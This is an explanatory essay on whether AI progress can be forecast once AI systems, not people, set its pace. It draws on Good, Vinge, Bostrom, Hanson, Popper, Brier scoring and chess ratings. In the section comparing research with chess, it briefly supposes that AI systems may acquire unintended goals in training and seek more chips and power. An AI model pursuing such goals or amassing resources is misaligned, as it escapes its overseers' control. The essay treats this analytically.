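# Can progress that people no longer pace be forecast?

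## What does it mean for AI, not people, to set the pace of progress?

For most of the history of artificial intelligence (AI), people did all the work of improving it, from coming up with ideas to writing code, running experiments and judging the results. The speed of progress therefore depended mainly on how much human researchers could do, a condition called human pace-setting. AI systems now do a good deal of this work. Some writers expect them to take over so much of it that human effort stops being the main limit on progress, and some add that forecasting will fail from then on.

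This expectation rests on a feedback loop. An AI system helps researchers build a better one, which then helps them more with the next. This can happen in many ways. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, mentions AI that designs better chips, makes training the next model more efficient and therefore faster, or adjusts its own internal settings. The whole process is usually called "recursive self-improvement", but people mean different things by the term. Ord applies it even where humans still do almost all the work, whereas Anthropic, a leading AI company, reserves it in its essay *When AI builds itself* for a system that designs and develops its successor entirely on its own.

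### From von Neumann to the laboratories

The idea long predates any machine that could act on it. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary of the mathematician, his friend and colleague Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching an "essential singularity" in history "beyond which human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, for instance by growing to infinity. The remark is a paraphrase of an informal conversation, and it includes no date, no mechanism and no mention of machines that design machines.

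The statistician I. J. Good described how machines could come to set the pace in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He also gave an economic reason to build one. A machine with ordinary human abilities would be poor value, since human brains can be made more cheaply in the traditional way, but he thought it fairly probable that for twice the money the machine could be ultraintelligent.

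The weak word here is "unquestionably". A machine that can design one better machine may find the next improvement harder, and the one after that harder still. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, make this objection to Good directly: the explosion may not follow if good ideas become harder to find, or if the loop runs short of something that more intelligence cannot replace. (They also use "intelligence explosion" more strictly than most, for capabilities that go to infinity in a finite time. The ordinary meaning is a very rapid AI-driven rise in AI capability, with nothing infinite about it.)

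Good expected the best intellectual work to come from people and machines in very close partnership until the ultraintelligent machine arrived. That is a fair description of an AI laboratory today. By May 2026, Anthropic's AI model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. People still chose most of the goals, decided which results to trust and recognised dead ends. Even so, progress has sped up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR, a research group that tests AI systems, put the recent pace of capability gains at Anthropic at roughly twice that of March 2024 to October 2025.

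### What holds progress back

Progress can speed up while people still set its pace. Suppose an AI research project takes ten weeks, with five spent writing code, four deciding what to try and checking the results, and one waiting for computers to run the experiments. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the project takes five and a half weeks. Its progress multiplier, measured against the same project with no help from AI, is about 1.8. This is AI-driven acceleration, meaning faster progress in AI that comes from AI doing or aiding AI research. But people still spend four of those five and a half weeks deciding and checking, so the laboratory needs more people, or quicker ones, to go faster still.

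If AI also does the deciding and checking ten times as fast, the project shrinks to 1.9 weeks, the multiplier rises to about 5.3, and the single week of computing takes up more than half of the total. Hiring more researchers would now achieve very little, so people stopped setting the pace somewhere between the first case and this one. Better AI would not help much either, because even an infinitely fast AI researcher would have to wait a week for the experiments, which caps the multiplier at ten. The way to go faster is to shorten that week.

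The parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole, a principle computer engineers call Amdahl's law. This has already happened at Anthropic, where human review of code became a bottleneck as Claude produced more of it.

Several things could replace people as the main limit on progress. Cunningham and colleagues list good data and the computing power needed to run experiments, run the AI researchers themselves and train new models. The supply of AI labour is limited because every additional AI researcher needs chips to run on. In the most automated future that Anthropic describes, the pace of AI development depends entirely on computing power, or on how quickly AI systems find more efficient algorithms.

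Human pace-setting is about how much researchers can do, so it can end while people keep the power to stop the work. A government could still cap the speed of a laboratory whose human staff contribute almost nothing to its progress, and Ord mentions limits on capability gains per month and enforced pauses as possible rules. Companies might also keep people in jobs that AI could do, because of regulation or because they are slow to change.

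### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

The laboratory that cuts its time per project from ten weeks to 1.9, and stays there, is faster but no longer accelerating. Self-sustaining acceleration is a much stronger condition, in which progress keeps speeding up even when human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stay fixed. Whether the loop can do that is a different question from whether people have dropped out of it, and the difference is visible in the shape of the growth.

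Suppose a measure of AI capability starts at 1 and reaches 2 after two years. Under linear growth, it gains the same amount every year. Under exponential growth, it doubles every two years. Under hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and in this example it takes half as long.

| Level | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | year 2 | year 2 | year 2 |
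| 4 | year 6 | year 4 | year 3 |
| 8 | year 14 | year 6 | year 3.5 |
| 16 | year 30 | year 8 | year 3.75 |
| 32 | year 62 | year 10 | year 3.875 |

The hyperbolic column follows a toy model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985 and that Ord retells. In the model, AI does the research that doubles the speed of computers, and it runs on those computers. Each doubling makes the AI researchers twice as fast, which halves the wait for the next doubling. The waits of two years, one year, half a year and so on add up to four years, so the model gives an infinite value at year 4. Ord doubts that anyone working on such models believes this would really happen. Something would interfere first, most obviously the generation time (the time one round of improvement takes), which can hardly shrink to nothing.

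The start of this example is the troublesome part for a forecaster. After one year, the linear path is at 1.5, the exponential path is at 1.41, and the hyperbolic path, the explosive one, is lowest at 1.33. Measures of AI capability are rough, and with an error of about 10% in each measurement, nobody could reliably tell these paths apart from the first year's data, even though they lead to completely different outcomes a few years later. Knowing that AI progress has sped up is useful, but it isn't enough to identify which curve the progress is on.

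### Forecasts and how to score them

A forecast here means a probability attached to an event that either happens or does not. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave at least a 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). His forecast specifies a probability, an event and a deadline, and most statements about the future of AI lack at least one of these.

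It still needs resolution criteria, a rule fixed in advance for deciding whether the event happened. The word "fully" makes that rule hard to write. In April 2026 Anthropic described a research project in which AI agents designed every experiment, while people picked the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. If an AI trained its successor in the same way, reasonable people could disagree about whether Clark was right. They should settle that question before the deadline, because afterwards they will know which answer favors their side.

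With a rule in place, anyone can score the forecast. The standard tool comes from a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. For a yes-or-no event, the common form of the Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Take Clark's figure as exactly 60%:

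- If the event happens, the score is (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16.
- If it does not, the score is (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36.

Saying 50% earns 0.25 either way, so that is what a shrug is worth. (Brier's original version also adds the squared error on "no", which doubles all these numbers and gives a range from 0 to 2.)

Brier wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to say anything other than what they believed, and his score does that. Someone who believes 60% and says 60% can expect a score of 0.24 on average. Saying 90% to sound bold worsens the expected score to 0.33.

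But a single score reveals very little. Events with a 60% chance fail to happen four times in ten, so a miss would not show that Clark's figure was bad. Judging a forecaster takes many forecasts. One test is calibration, which means that events given a 70% chance should happen about 70% of the time. Calibration is not enough, as Brier's example of ten rain forecasts shows. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who said "30%" every time would have been perfectly calibrated without distinguishing wet days from dry ones. That forecaster would have scored 0.42 on Brier's original scale. The actual forecasts did better, scoring 0.19.

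Weather forecasters can test their predictions every day. People will presumably stop setting the pace of AI research only once, if they ever do, so nobody can build a track record of forecasting that event. Any evidence of a forecaster's skill has to come from other questions, and it is uncertain how far that skill carries over to this one.

### A target that one can forecast

Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and he added that the machine would transform society "in an unimaginable way".

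The first part is a coherent target for a forecast. Observers can apply the definition, at least in clear cases such as the year 2000, when no machine came close to surpassing all human intellectual activity. Anyone who waited could learn the outcome. Some relevant evidence was available in 1965, though it was thin, and Good reasoned from the number of neurons in the brain and the likely speed of future circuits. His forecast can also be roughly scored. He gave no exact number, but he put the probability above 50% and the event did not happen, so his Brier score is worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have earned.

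The second part can't be scored, because an observer in 2000 would have no way to check whether a change had been unimaginable in 1965. No evidence could count for or against it. That doesn't make the statement false or silly, but it does mean the statement isn't a forecast.

A coherent forecasting target needs a definition that observers can apply, an outcome they can learn, present evidence that bears on it, and forecasts that can be scored. It is unclear whether the end of human pace-setting meets these requirements. Its definition contains the word "mainly", which needs a threshold, such as the point in the ten-week example where human work falls below half of the total time. The outcome could be hard to learn because private companies hold the facts. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the assessors had unusual access, but Anthropic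 redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. The evidence requirement looks easier to meet. The probability that human pace-setting ends should rise if AI systems take over the choice of research problems, and fall if their progress on that kind of judgement stalls.

A forecast can address four questions that people often confuse: whether the change happens, when it happens, how fast progress goes afterwards, and what the world is like then. Clark's forecast combines the first two, since the remaining 40% covers both a world where no AI ever trains its successor and a world where one does so in 2029. It doesn't cover speed. Once people no longer set the pace, research could run five times as fast and stay at that rate for lack of chips, or it could follow something like the hyperbolic column of the table.

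The state of the world after AI starts setting the pace depends on much besides AI research. Anthropic points out that however intelligent AI becomes, learning what a drug does over decades of use will still take decades, and an election cannot be held sooner than the constitution allows. The company also says it cannot predict what fully automated AI development would mean for most people's daily lives. The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge was also describing that later world when he claimed, in the Alignment Forum's summary, that progress after the arrival of smarter-than-human minds would be beyond human comprehension. Whether a forecast is coherent may depend on the question, so Vinge could be right about that world while people can still bet on the date of the change, score their forecasts and get them wrong.

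## Can an event be defined by its unpredictability?

In *Technological Singularity*, an essay for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that technology would soon create minds more intelligent than humans. They could come from AI, computer networks, closer links between people and machines, or biology. He thought it fair to call their arrival a singularity because it would be a point "where our old models must be discarded".

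The essay's best-known image is an "opaque wall across the future". Vinge wrote that writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology may do, were perhaps the first to feel it. They had once set their most extravagant inventions millions of years ahead, but now their careful extrapolations soon reached the unknowable. The economist Robin Hanson later quoted the image in criticizing Vinge, along with a stronger remark that things beyond the wall are "completely unknowable".

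Vinge made one claim about an event and another about what people can know of its consequences. He defined the event as the arrival of superhuman intelligence, which he called "the essence of the Singularity", so an observer could confirm it by examining the new minds, without asking whether anyone had foreseen the results. The event is named for its unpredictability, but it could still occur if Vinge were wrong and people could predict its consequences.

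He also said a good deal about the supposedly unknowable world, which he couldn't have done if it were truly unknowable. He considered human extinction, immortality, and humanlike machines doing lowly jobs inside larger minds. He thought the "best guesses" would come from considering minds that differ from ours in kind, not just in speed. He wrote that people, as the initiators, were free to set initial conditions that would make events less harmful, though it might not be clear which nudge was right.

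### A wall or a fog

Hanson wanted the idea examined properly, so in 1998 he invited 34 people to comment on it for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, Vinge replied to them, and a two-week debate followed on the email list of the Extropians, a community of technological optimists.

One of the thirteen was Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at the London School of Economics, who found at least three separate ideas in the word "singularity". Verticality means that technological progress becomes extremely fast. Superintelligence is the creation of minds far more capable than human ones. Unpredictability means that people cannot know beforehand what the world will be like afterwards. Bostrom asked whether, if verticality and superintelligence came true but unpredictability failed, to say that there was no singularity or that there was one and Vinge had been mistaken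 about its nature.

Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but unpredictability is a poor way to define an event. If superintelligent machines arrived and transformed the economy within a month, much as one obscure economist had predicted, it would be odd to say that the event had not happened because someone had predicted it.

His main objection was that the claim is too strong. Full unpredictability means that nothing can be known about the later world. People would then have no reason to try to steer events, because they couldn't anticipate the results of their actions. This doesn't refute the claim, since a true claim can have unwelcome consequences, but it does mean that Vinge couldn't consistently hold the claim in full while urging people to choose good initial conditions.

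Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* offers a later definition that keeps "inherent unpredictability" but tries to avoid this result. It argues that because people can expect superintelligent beings to have ideas and intentions beyond present imagination, they can expect profound change without knowing what it will be. That is reasonable, but "profound change" is already a prediction, so the unpredictability is only partial.

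Bostrom (1997) pointed out in *Predictions from Philosophy?* that anyone who asserts total ignorance also needs to argue for it. He thought superintelligence might even make some things easier to predict. As minds gain power over the world, its condition depends more on what they want, so a forecaster who knew their values would know a lot about the outcome. But forecasters may well not know them. In his symposium comment, Bostrom conceded that designers could give a machine the wrong values by mistake, and that even a known goal might not reveal much. People could know that a machine was maximising pleasure without knowing what physical arrangement of the universe produces the most of it.

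Michael Nielsen, a physicist, took "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable". He counted any judgment that some futures are more likely than others as a prediction. Before the 1996 US presidential election, for example, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the available information justified a very high probability that he would. Ruling out an outcome also counts, so Nielsen could make predictions about a superintelligence without knowing how it thinks. He expected that even a dominant AI would be unable to send signals faster than light or solve certain computing problems that mathematicians have proved intractable. He was much less sure that people could predict what most of them would want to know, which is how it would affect social, political and economic institutions.

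Nielsen's bar also shows a problem with total ignorance. Suppose a forecaster knows nothing about the later world and gives every outcome the same probability. If the outcomes are "people survive" and "people die out", survival gets 50%. If the forecaster splits survival into "people survive and govern themselves" and "people survive under the rule of machines", each of the three outcomes gets a third, and the chance of survival rises to 67% even though the forecaster has learned nothing. Total ignorance therefore doesn't correspond to any one set of probabilities, and a usable claim of unpredictability has to specify which question nobody can answer well.

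According to Nielsen, Vinge's view needed three hypotheses to be true:

- **Dominant AI:** within a few decades, AI dominates every area of life in which human superiority has mattered.
- **Incomprehensibility:** if that happens, people cannot make predictions beyond that point.
- **Defeatism:** new technology will make possible anything that physics allows, so trying to predict is pointless.

He considered the first highly questionable and the other two far too pessimistic. He argued against defeatism by pointing out that people are still discovering what physics allows. In 1982 two groups of researchers proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s. One can also accept that AI will become dominant but reject the other two hypotheses, as Bostrom roughly does.

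Hanson's own comment questioned whether the wall exists. He saw "no sharp horizon", only a view that "fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual", though he allowed that new kinds of minds might make the future somewhat harder to foresee. He also noted that Vinge had used present-day concepts of mind to reach his ideas about strange future minds, which would be hard to do if those concepts were useless for the purpose.

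If forecasting failed abruptly at some point in the future, people could put a date on an event defined by its unpredictability. But if forecasts are good one year ahead, poor at ten years and almost worthless at fifty, any boundary is a matter of choice. It also moves forward as time passes, so nobody ever reaches it, and it differs from person to person. Alexander Chislenko, another of the commentators, preferred the phrase "Concept Horizon" because it implies an observer. He thought that the point had already arrived for most people, since they had never understood how their civilisation was changing.

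Several participants worried that people stopped thinking about the later world once they called it "unknowable". Hanson quoted the futurist Anders Sandberg, who complained that discussions often ended with someone saying that nobody can predict anything about it. Sandberg said this ended further inquiry, much as invoking the will of God does for believers. His main target was a quasi-religious version of the singularity in which people turn into something beyond understanding. Hanson added that many of Vinge's fans regularly rebuked those who tried to analyse the later world, and he asked Vinge to rebuke those fans.

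### What Vinge gave up

In his reply, Vinge argued that a few more years of technical progress could plausibly produce superhuman intelligence, and that this would produce forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. He called this the "mild form" of his claim and still thought it very credible. His intuition still favoured the strong form, but he admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, and that a more level-headed view had come to seem more plausible to him over the previous five or ten years. He suggested that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person's, but that everything going on beneath it would give it extraordinarily good intuition.

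This concedes a lot, because "unknowable" is absolute, whereas "less understandable" is a matter of degree. If the milder claim is true, forecasts of the later world will be worse than forecasts of earlier technological change, but they may still be better than guessing. The milder claim also cannot serve as a definition, since many developments have been harder to understand than the ones before them. Vinge himself still made forecasts. In mid-September he ranked several scenarios by likelihood. He put an abrupt takeoff through vast networks of small devices first, followed by no singularity at all, because people fail to manage the complexity of software.

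The concession satisfied Hanson at first. On the second day of the debate, Hanson (1998) wrote in *Singularity*, a post to the email list, that Vinge had mostly persuaded him that "unknowable" was not meant literally, and that the central issue was now timing. Nine days later he was disappointed, complaining that Vinge seemed to mean by "singularity" only that big changes will come when superhumans do. The complaint is fair, since the mild claim is easier to defend than the strong one mainly because it rules out so little.

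Vinge still thought the change would be a difference in kind. In a message that Hanson (1998) forwarded to the list on 19 September, he explained why he wouldn't replace "singularity" with "horizon". He argued that the flexible human mind had coped with past technological horizons, but that this change would very likely be as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human. He thought it would also strain personal identity. A child includes everything the embryo was, yet it seems wrong to describe the child as an embryo that has moved along to better things. But he agreed that a person who became superhuman would more properly regard the change as a horizon. The unpredictability therefore depends on the observer, as Chislenko had said.

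Seven years later, Vinge (2005) used similar wording in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, describing what comes after the singularity as "intrinsically less knowable/predictable" than previous technological advances. "Intrinsically" implies that the difficulty lies in the subject itself, so more data and harder work would not fully remove it.

Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, pointed out that at a mathematical singularity "some regularity property is lost", but nothing has to become infinite. The function |x|, which removes the minus sign from a number, is an example. At −3, −2 and −1 its values are 3, 2 and 1, so someone extending the line would expect −1 at x = 1, but the value there is 1. The old rule stops working at zero, and an equally simple rule replaces it.

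Even if an old model fails at some point, other models may still work beyond it. Vinge needed a further argument to get from "our old models must be discarded" to "unknowable", and he mostly offered a comparison between people and animals. A forecaster can also say in advance where a model will stop working. Vinge's 1993 essay mentions Gunther Stent, who predicted that progress would end but said that the development of transhuman intelligence would break his projections.

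The word "unknowable" appears again in *Non-Singularity scenarios*, Stewart Brand's summary of another of Vinge's talks, where it describes the other side of the singularity. Brand may have chosen the word himself.

### Three schools and where they conflict

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had also commented in 1998, tried to clarify the vocabulary in a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supports his work. He wrote that people were mixing three schools of thought into a "Singularity paste". Each school has a core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

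| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change | Change follows smooth curves, so people can date new technologies fairly precisely |
| Event horizon | Minds smarter than people will make the future different in kind | The future after such minds arrive is absolutely unpredictable |
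| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds will be better at making minds smarter still | The process runs away and quickly produces superintelligence |

Yudkowsky named the inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil as an advocate of accelerating change, Vinge as an advocate of the event horizon, and Good and himself as advocates of the intelligence explosion. He argued that the core claims of the three ideas support one another, but that their strong claims tend to contradict one another. He gave the example of someone who predicts what 2099 will be like by extending Moore's law, the long-running exponential improvement in computer chips, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Believers in a strict event horizon will object that nobody can predict what such minds will do, and believers in an intelligence explosion will object that progress will be much faster than the curve suggests. These two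 objections also contradict each other, because "much faster" is a prediction about a world that believers in a strict event horizon consider absolutely unpredictable.

But smooth curves conflict with the horizon only when someone uses them to forecast what happens after the event. Suppose a curve puts the arrival of smarter-than-human AI in 2045, based on data from a world without such minds. A believer in the horizon may doubt the curve, but the horizon gives no reason to reject the date. It would be an obstacle to using the same curve for 2099. Vinge distrusted curves in general. In his April 2005 talk he advised his audience not to buy any trend extrapolation, however sophisticated, and to work out several scenarios and watch for symptoms of each. That objection to the method doesn't depend on believing in a singularity.

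Yudkowsky also believed that a school of thought needs premises and conclusions, not just a definition. If people define the singularity as the point beyond which they can't predict, then "nobody can predict what follows the singularity" is true by definition and conveys nothing about the world. If they define it as the arrival of smarter-than-human minds, the same sentence becomes a claim that could be false.

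Some later writers have defined the event separately from its unpredictability, while others have not. In *The Singularity*, a reply to critics of an earlier article, Chalmers defines a singularity as a rapid rise to superintelligence through successive generations of systems, a definition that doesn't mention prediction. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) counted nine meanings of the term, including the prediction horizon, and noted that Vinge's own essay uses several of them. According to AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI safety, AI alignment researchers no longer use the word much.

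### Dating an event without seeing past it

Knowing when something will happen is different from knowing what will follow. The law fixes the date of the next US presidential election years in advance, but nobody knows who will win. Engineers can estimate which buildings would fall in a large earthquake, even though nobody can predict the day it will happen.

Vinge did not contradict himself when he gave a range of years for the arrival of superhuman intelligence and also called its aftermath unknowable, because the evidence about the date appears before the arrival. He listed some of that evidence. If the singularity was coming, machines would take over higher and higher levels of work, and true technological unemployment would finally appear. If it was not, improvements in hardware would level off because people couldn't automate the design work. Anyone could watch for these signs without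 knowing anything about superhuman minds.

The date may still be hard to predict for separate reasons. Vinge thought the transition might take less than 100 hours and come without obvious precursors. If so, forecasters could do little more than estimate a rough chance per year.

Forecasting when an event will happen also takes a little knowledge of what comes after it, because someone has to be around to check whether it happened. Vinge's mild claim is compatible with having that knowledge. But if what follows the event were literally "completely unknowable", people couldn't predict even that anyone would be there to score the forecast.

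Vinge's event is the arrival of superhuman intelligence, which might come some years after people stop setting the pace of AI research. Suppose people stop setting the pace in 2030 and superhuman intelligence arrives later. A forecaster in 2026 can estimate the first date by studying a period in which human effort still limits progress. But the second date depends on how fast research goes after 2030, so it can't be predicted if that speed is unpredictable.

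## Can people forecast discoveries they could not make?

If AI takes over most of AI research, progress will depend on discoveries that people did not make and perhaps could not have made. A forecaster in 2026 doesn't know what those discoveries will be. The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957; Spanish edition, *La miseria del historicismo*, 1972) that nobody can know future discoveries in advance, and that this makes the course of history unpredictable.

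### Popper's argument

Popper was attacking what he called historicism, the view that the main aim of the social sciences is to predict history, and that they can do so by finding the laws or trends beneath it. His refutation has five steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
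3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. There can then be no theory of historical development that supports predictions as theoretical physics does.
5. Historicism therefore aims at something impossible, and it collapses.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. Popper found this step convincing in itself, because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* uses the internet as an example. If people in 1957 had had a clear idea of how the internet would work, that idea would have been part of the knowledge of 1957.

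Popper accepted that this was not a proof. He argued at greater length elsewhere that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods, because it can get the answer only after the event. As a rough illustration, a computer running at full speed might be due to finish a calculation on Friday. To announce the answer on Wednesday, it would have to finish by Wednesday, and the answer would then no longer be a future result. Popper also applied the argument to whole societies of predictors.

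The longer argument is about predicting oneself, so a faster predictor might still be able to predict a slower one. A superhuman AI, for example, could perhaps foresee some of what human mathematicians will prove next year. That doesn't help human forecasters, who would be the slower predictors.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* makes the good objection that the second step is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later and don't know now, then nobody knows it now. A professor could truthfully tell a class that they can't know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to, but that wouldn't show that the exam contains any such questions. Logic alone can't show that the future holds unforeseen discoveries either. The history of science makes such discoveries very likely, though, and the article's author would agree.

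### What the argument leaves open

The second step does not fully support the third. Early in the twentieth century, some people predicted television without knowing how to build one, an example also used in the Mises Wire article. They knew what the device would do, and for many forecasts that is enough. A doctor can predict that a cheap malaria vaccine that always worked would save hundreds of thousands of lives a year, even though nobody knows its formula. A training method that needed half as much computing power would let a laboratory train two AI models with the computing power it now uses for one, however the method worked.

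People can also forecast the cost of research without knowing its results, as governments do when they pay for a telescope. They can sometimes forecast the rate of discovery too. If a drug company tests 100 compounds, and one in ten similar compounds succeeded in the past, it can expect about ten successes without knowing which compounds will succeed. If the results are independent, fewer than four or more than sixteen successes would be surprising.

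Popper did not deny any of this. He wrote that his argument rules out predicting events only to the extent that new knowledge may influence them. He objected to unconditional prophecy, but thought economists could test their theories by predicting what would happen under certain conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Karl Popper*, he thought astronomers could predict eclipses long in advance only because the solar system is isolated, stationary and repetitive. AI research is not isolated, stationary or repetitive.

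He also distinguished laws, which hold everywhere, from trends, which can change or reverse when the conditions behind them change. People no longer setting the pace of progress would be such a change. Trends in AI might continue through it, but a forecaster who extends them needs a reason to think they will. Growth equations are one attempt to provide that reason.

*Historical Laws* (1959), a review of Popper's work, often could not identify anyone who held the theory Popper was attacking. Most AI forecasters don't hold it either, since they offer probabilities, not laws of history. But Popper's argument does apply to them as summarized by Richard McDonough, who thinks Popper refuted some forms of historicism. In his summary, unforeseen advances in knowledge might thwart any prediction about human development. This is a good reason to avoid 99% confidence in a forecast, but it doesn't rule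 out 60%.

### Predicting the win but not the moves

A chess player who could predict every move of a stronger opponent could make those moves and would be just as strong. So the weaker player can't predict them all, but can be fairly sure of losing. Yudkowsky calls this Vingean uncertainty. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, uses as its main example Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers could not tell where it would move, but they knew it would try to win, so they could predict the consequences of its moves better than the moves themselves.

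Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, which turn a lead of D points into an expected score per game:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. With a 400-point lead, the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91, so the stronger player should score about nine points in a ten-game match. A 200-point lead gives 0.76, and an 800-point lead gives 0.99.

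Suppose an observer can guess each of the stronger player's moves correctly half the time, which is generous. The chance of guessing 40 moves in a row is about one in a trillion. But if we ignore draws, the same observer can give the stronger player a 91% chance of winning and expect a Brier score of about 0.08, far better than the 0.25 from a forecast of 50%.

Someone can know a lot about the result of a game while knowing little about the moves that will produce it. The Arbital article explains this with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. On each turn, you assign a probability to every move that Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks a move at random using those probabilities. Your forecast for the next move is the same for both players, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and have a much better chance against RandomBlue. A move you thought unlikely is probably a blunder if RandomBlue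 makes it, but if Deep Blue makes it, Deep Blue has probably found something you missed, and your position is worse than you thought. You forecast the result using what you know about how each player chooses its moves, which the probabilities for single moves leave out.

People can put sensible probabilities on moves too. *Time and Difficulty* (Regan, 2024) describes a model that does this by using a strong chess program to judge how good each legal move is. That should work well for players weaker than the program, but there is no better program to judge the strongest player's moves. A forecaster can always give each of 20 legal moves a 5% chance, but this forecast would be almost useless despite being perfectly calibrated.

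An AI system that designs a more capable successor has the same problem. It can't work out everything the successor will do, so it has to judge the successor by the results it is likely to produce.

### Where research differs from chess

The chess forecast works because the observer knows the player's goal, the rules stay the same, and the player's strength can be measured reliably. AI-led research meets each of these conditions much less fully.

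A laboratory may tell its AI systems to build a more capable model, but people disagree about how to measure capability, and the systems may also have picked up other goals in training. A forecaster can still predict some things without knowing the goal. The Arbital article suggests that if people found a well-designed alien machine with superconducting cables, they could guess that the cables carried electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity was for. Similarly, one might expect an AI system with unknown goals to seek more chips and power, since these are useful for most purposes, without knowing what it will do with them.

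Every chess game also ends in a win or a draw, and the clock limits how long it can take. In research, a training method 100 times as efficient as today's may not exist, and then no amount of skill will find it. If it does exist, nobody can say in advance whether the search will take a month or ten years. Discoveries can also change the problem, as when a new kind of chip makes a hopeless method practical.

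A chess player's strength is rated from earlier games against other rated players. A newly trained AI researcher has no such record, and the problem it is working on has no rating. If a laboratory established that its AI was 400 points better at research than the best human team, that would be a good reason to bet on the AI over the team, but it wouldn't show whether either would solve the problem by 2030.

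The comparison is therefore much more useful for forecasting who will come out ahead than for forecasting when people will stop setting the pace of research or how fast it will go afterwards.

### Goldfish, people and insects

Vinge used a different comparison, quoted in Max More's *Remembering Vernor Vinge*. Vinge thought that if Mark Twain were brought forward to 1997, someone could explain to him how the world worked in a day or two, but a goldfish given the same explanation would remain "permanently clueless". Vinge believed that people would be in the goldfish's position after superhuman minds arrived.

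Hanson thought that people could probably grasp the general nature of a superhuman mind if someone explained it. He rejected the idea that intelligence is a single scale on which each creature is baffled by those well above it. In his view, goldfish fail to understand people mainly because they seem unable to understand anything abstract. Theories of logic and computation draw a sharp line between general systems, which can express a vast range of ideas, and much more limited ones. Hanson counted people among the general systems because they have general language. He added that groups can manage things too complex for any one person. Engineers build airliners, for example, though no single engineer understands every part.

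I find Hanson's reply convincing about understanding but much weaker about forecasting. Twain could have understood 1997 after a day or two of explanation, but that doesn't mean he could have predicted it in 1897, because someone had to discover antibiotics and transistors before anyone could explain them to him. Vinge also noted that, on Hanson's account, understanding might come slowly. If AI research moved quickly, people might understand each discovery only after several more had replaced it.

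Hal Finney, who took part in the email debate that followed, questioned the comparison. Insects probably don't understand anything, he argued, so it is unfair to ask whether they understand people. He proposed asking instead whether an insect's simple model of the world works when applied to humans, and it often does. A butterfly flees from large animals, including people, and some people do try to catch it. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have done very well living among people. Finney concluded that people might likewise be right about some simple things concerning superhuman minds without coming close to understanding their thoughts.

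The butterfly shows that a crude model can be useful, but its model had a long time to develop. Large animals ate or trampled insects for millions of years before people existed, and the insects that reacted badly left fewer descendants. That history did not prepare them for insecticide. People would be meeting superhuman minds for the first time, without a similar history of trial and error. But unlike butterflies, they could reason about dangers they had never met.

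### Limits that apply to any mind

Nielsen's point that no mind can send signals faster than light supports some specific forecasts. Light takes about three minutes to travel from Earth to Mars, even when the planets are at their closest. So in 2100, anyone on Earth who sends a question to Mars, however clever they are, will still wait at least six minutes for an answer. This forecast could fail only if physicists are wrong about the speed of light.

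Other physical limits apply to prediction itself. AI Impacts, a research group, gives the example of a pinball bouncing between round disks. Each bounce multiplies the uncertainty about the ball's position by about five. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom has grown about 240 million times and is as large as a disk. Nobody can measure the ball's position more precisely than the size of an atom, so nobody can predict its path beyond 12 bounces. A superhuman mind would predict no better, although it might make the prediction unnecessary by catching the ball.

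Mathematics sets limits too. Nielsen's example in the 1998 symposium was Succinct Circuit Value, the problem of finding a computing circuit's output from a compressed description of the circuit. A description a few hundred symbols long can specify a circuit with more parts than there are atoms in the observable universe. Mathematicians have proved that no ordinary step-by-step method can solve every case efficiently, however intelligent its designer. Vinge had once suggested that any goal people could state and objectively measure might be attainable after the singularity. He agreed that Nielsen had found clear goals that could not be attained.

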